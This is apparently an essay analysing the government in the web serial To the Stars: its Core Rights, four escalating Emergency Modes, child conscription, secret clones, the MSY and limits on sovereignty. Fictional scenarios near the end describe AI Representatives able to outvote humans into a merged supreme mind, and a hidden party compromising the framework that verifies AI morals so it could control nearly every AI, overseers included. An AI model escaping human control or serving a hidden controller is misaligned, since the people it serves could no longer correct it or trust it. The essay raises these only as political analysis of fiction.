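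Whatever is on the list, the state still has a lot of power. In chapter 1, couples need permits to have children, and nobody suggests that this is an emergency measure.

### Governance ideology

According to alicemaz, the Core Rights rest on human dignity, which people can only take on faith, while Governance ideology is a set of working rules that the state follows because they are useful and could drop if they stopped being useful. alicemaz compares this ideology to real-world liberalism, which sets the bounds of political argument without being sacred, and warns that people often present rules of convenience as moral truths to give them undeserved authority.

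Governance seems to do this too. Citizens' implants have built-in restrictions on silent conversation and virtual reality, and a ticket for virtual reality time is exorbitantly expensive. Ryouko sums up the official reasoning as "Anything else would be inhuman, after all." She may be being sarcastic, but she has evidently learned to justify the high price as a way of protecting people's humanity. But human Representatives spend their working lives in virtual reality with heavily altered brains. Governance exempts the people who run it from much of what it asks of everyone else, and relies on the Volokhov Criterion to keep them human.

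The rules about the body allow modifications that are convenient, practical or safe, such as hair that untangles itself, and ban any that would take a person too far from ordinary human experience. TV Tropes describes a group of geneticists who thought this too strict. They founded a colony of floating cities, like those proposed for Venus, and gradually altered its people so that they could attach wings and tails. Around the third generation, some colonists decided that the changes hadn't gone far enough, and the dispute became a civil war. Giant sacks of gas held the cities up, and few people survived the fighting. Governance could cite this as proof that modification divides people, although the cities' reliance on gas probably did more of the damage than the modifications did.

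Governance also restricts interstellar travel and communication. According to alicemaz, it noticed that Earth had become a monoculture and feared that humanity would be less robust if the colonies did too, so it tried to keep them different. TV Tropes instead reads the price of leaving Earth as a way to push restless people over a hundred into the army. The rules for veterans fit that reading better, because anyone who survives military service may travel without limit and settle in any colony, even after a century of absorbing Earth's culture. The limit on communication is harder to explain as recruitment, so Governance may have both motives.

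### The four Emergency Modes

The textbook passages in alicemaz describe four levels of emergency, each more efficient than the last but involving greater sacrifices of liberty, convention and ideology.

Level One is a session of every existing Representative, each of whom must give at least some computing time to the crisis. It is unclear who may call one. Governance last held one after the aliens attacked Aurora Colony, and ended it three weeks after the battle of New Athens, in which the magical girls came out of hiding and defeated the alien fleet. Nobody has activated a higher level.

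A majority of that session can vote for Level Two. If each Representative has one vote, the AIs, who make up about 53% of the total, could pass it without any human support. All the members of the Directorate would then merge into a single super-Representative, also called Governance, which would hold supreme sovereignty. Its consciousness would contain every human and AI Representative, every advisory AI and most of the military's AIs. This is the technocracy that the founders built Governance to avoid, as the textbook's author admits. Citizens could no longer look up committee meetings, because the whole argument would take place inside one mind. Philosophers in the story debate whether it would be closer to a "Supreme Dictator" or a "Philosopher‐King".

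The textbook's author presumes that the Representatives would do this only if aliens were about to invade Earth, but no rule seems to stop them from voting for it sooner. It is also unclear who could reverse the merger, apart from the merged mind itself.

The merged mind can call Level Three on its own. It would take the name Humanity, conscript every citizen and open a two-way connection between each citizen's brain and the nearest computing network, to send orders and receive information. Level Three also suspends the Core Rights. It is expected to be used only if Earth is invaded and about to fall, but again the mind would decide whether that point had come. The textbook emphasises that the orders would not compel obedience, so a citizen could still refuse. That is limited reassurance, because she would already be a soldier and the government could execute people again.

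Level Four requires the direct approval of ninety percent of human citizens and AIs. It would permanently activate everyone's Emergency Safety Package and bring about "the mechanization of all Human interaction". Chapter 1 probably shows one of these packages in use. When a demon attacks Ryouko by the river, a mechanical voice in her head detects her adrenaline and asks, "Activate Emergency Mode?" She agrees, and her legs become stronger and her lungs hold more air. She is grateful for the help, which lasts only a few minutes. According to TV Tropes, civilians' emergency systems can also suppress emotion, advise people what to do and tell them when they can no longer save themselves. Directives would still not be compulsory at Level Four, though few people might object to them with their emotions suppressed.

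Citizens vote directly only on this last step. The ninety percent threshold is high, but its effect depends on how the state counts votes. If it pooled humans and AIs, and there were nine AIs for every human, the AIs could approve Level Four by themselves. If it needed ninety percent of each group, a little over a tenth of humanity could block it. It would also matter if Level Three were already in force, because the voters would then be conscripts without Core Rights, and the government would have direct access to their brains.

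According to TV Tropes, a majority vote of mankind activates the Emergency Modes. The passage in alicemaz contradicts this and is more reliable because it is Hieronym's own text. TV Tropes also gives a reason to fear the last levels. People in the story suspect that the aliens once crossed a similar threshold and never came back, which would explain why all of them are hostile.

### What the war has changed without an emergency

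For nearly all of the war, no Emergency Mode has been in force, so Governance has adopted some of its harshest measures under ordinary rules, with the Core Rights intact.

Conscription is the clearest case. The army takes ordinary volunteers only after age 100, so that they can reasonably say they have seen much of what life on Earth offers, but it may send a magical girl into combat at thirteen. She enters as a second lieutenant and gets excellent psychiatric care. The military may fly her parents out as often as every two weeks, or never if the doctors think that is better for her. She did agree to a contract, but a thirteen-year-old's agreement seems to justify little when the state hides the risks and forbids her parents to talk her out of it.

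According to TV Tropes, the military at first sent girls under thirteen straight to the front, and humanity might well have fallen without them. It withdrew them for training once the danger had eased and political pressure had grown. Some in the government are still pressing it to stop using children this way. The withdrawal is probably the best sign in the story that argument inside Governance can soften a wartime policy, though it also depended on the war becoming less desperate.

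Governance has broken other rules in secret. It breached the bans on extreme modification during the war, according to alicemaz, who doesn't name a chapter. Chapter 14 of *To the Stars* shows another example, when Yuma mentions that Ryouko has asked "to see her own clone". TV Tropes explains that the military grows a spare body for every magical girl at the front, in case the enemy destroys her own and leaves only her soul gem. The spare bodies have no minds, so it isn't obvious that anyone is wronged, but they are technically illegal. The authorities hide them because civilians might be disgusted or start to worry about the rights of clones.

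If the law on cloning is only a matter of ideology, the Directorate could have revised it openly. Instead it left the law standing, so citizens still believe in a limit that no longer holds. TV Tropes also describes a highly classified epigraph about the state's most secret research, which Governance organises so that neither its own law enforcement nor the researchers can tell who benefits. This keeps information from the state's own inspectors as well as the public. The Emergency Modes are dangerous, but they at least require someone to announce that the rules have changed.

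### The MSY and the conspiracies

The founders of Governance wanted an indivisible government, but the MSY was already operating in secret when they built it. The MSY began by helping local magical girls and running a delivery service. The epigraph to chapter 12 of *To the Stars* explains that better methods of hunting demons then produced so many grief cubes that most members could stop hunting and earn money. Julian Bradshaw's redacted history adds that the great families used their trusts to hide and launder the MSY's funds. By the eve of the Unification Wars, the MSY was quite possibly the most powerful organisation on the planet, according to TV Tropes. Most of it then fought for the United Front, helping to found Governance while continuing to hide from it.

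Governance's ignorance of the magical girls affects representation as well as power. MAR can't recommend a Representative for a group it has no information about, and a supervisory committee can't calculate how a decision will affect demon hunters if it doesn't know about demons. For most of its history, Governance presumably left the magical girls out of its welfare estimates.

Governance and the MSY have grown closer since the aliens came, and the MSY is now one of Governance's closest partners. Black Heart, the secret service that once protected the MSY's secrecy, now does intelligence work and special operations for Governance, and even knowing that it exists requires a clearance. The MSY also keeps practices that fit poorly with the Core Rights, although Governance went to war with a colony over mind control. Its Black Operations Subcommittee can approve a "Reformat", which uses magic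 to delete or replace a person's memories. In chapter 14, Yuma checks whether the subcommittee ever approved one for Joanne Valentin, the research director she is investigating. She finds no approval, but adds that this "doesn't mean it didn't happen".

Later chapters introduce powers that neither Governance nor the MSY controls. TV Tropes reports that both come to suspect between two and five conspiracies, some working together and some against each other. One almost certainly belongs to Akemi Homura, the magical girl who destroyed the alien fleet at New Athens and then vanished. The conspirators may have been active for decades and may be behind two attempts to kill Ryouko.

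The worst discovery is that an unknown party long ago compromised the Trusted Computing Framework, on which the story's AIs depend for their verified morals. That party could turn nearly every AI in human society into its agent, including the AI Representatives, the advisory AIs that watch the human Representatives for corruption, and MAR. This would also make Level Two far more dangerous, because the Representatives would be handing supreme power to a mind built largely from AIs that someone else could control.

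### Who can hold a sovereign to its limits

Even without conspirators, alicemaz sees a problem with any limit on a ruler. If the ruler is supreme, he can rewrite the limits or ignore them. If somebody else can force him to obey them, that person is the real ruler, and the same problem applies to that person. alicemaz connects this to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's view that the sovereign is whoever can declare a state of exception.

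By Schmitt's test, the Directorate isn't quite sovereign in ordinary times, although the textbook calls it that, because a majority of all the Representatives decides whether to go to Level Two. But the Directorate appoints and retires those Representatives, so it could in principle choose the voters beforehand. The Core Rights bind the Directorate only until its members merge, after which the resulting mind could suspend those rights without asking anyone.

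alicemaz rejects Schmitt's attitude, if not his logic, and prefers Cincinnatus, the Roman who took absolute power in a crisis and gave it back. Governance has one modest claim to the comparison. It ended the Level One session three weeks after New Athens, although the war went on. But Level One had cost it attention and computing time without giving it any new power over citizens, so this was an easy thing to give up.

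According to alicemaz, limits can still hold if enough people are willing to act against whoever breaks them. A judge can sentence a man to death but can't shoot him in the street, because others would stop or punish the judge. Coups are risky for the same reason, since the plotters need everyone else to go along. The common people of Rome won concessions from their rulers five times by walking out of the city.

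Governance's founders wanted no second power that could start a war, so people have no rival state to flee to, and few can afford to leave Earth anyway. According to TV Tropes, the nanomachines in every human body freeze the muscles of anyone who tries to attack another person, which makes a revolt hard to imagine. Level Two would merge the advocates, their inspectors and most of the army's AIs into one mind, so they could no longer restrain one another as separate institutions.

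The magical girls are the main exception. They have their own money and organisation, and the state can't fight the war without them. They also guard many of its leaders, much as the Praetorian Guard protected the emperors of Rome. When squads at the front run short of grief cubes, the MSY audits the supply itself, and Mami puts off questioning the distribution AIs because word might get out. Kyouko suspects the military may be letting wounded girls die to save resources, and protests that "This was not in the agreement." A group that has an agreement with the state is in a much better position than a tea master. But the MSY is a poor guardian for everyone else. alicemaz recalls that the Praetorians checked some bad emperors until they realised they could use their position to raise their own pay, and the MSY has its own secrets and powerful families to protect.

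alicemaz's other answer is civic virtue. Rulers once feared God or respected natural law, but alicemaz thinks such restraints work only while nobody can imagine questioning them. The Core Rights may already be open to question, since the state has a published procedure for suspending them. alicemaz therefore turns to cultivating people who care about the common good for its own sake, and quotes the Confucian philosopher Xunzi: "There are men who create order; there are no rules creating order of themselves".

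Governance has tried to make its AIs virtuous, but whoever controls the Trusted Computing Framework may control their consciences. The evidence about Governance's own virtue is mixed. After discovering a colony where a cult was trying to mass-produce magical girls, Governance told the public most of the truth. TV Tropes explains that a cover-up would have been nearly impossible, and that the cult's crimes made Governance look good.

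Ordinary soldiers provide a better example. In chapter 1, Kyouko describes half a platoon of infantry who risked everything to drag a wounded girl named Saya to safety, then never saw her again after the military sent her behind the lines. They demanded that Kyouko find out what had happened to her, and men two hundred years old cried in her office. Kyouko was the head of a church, but she couldn't trace the girl either.
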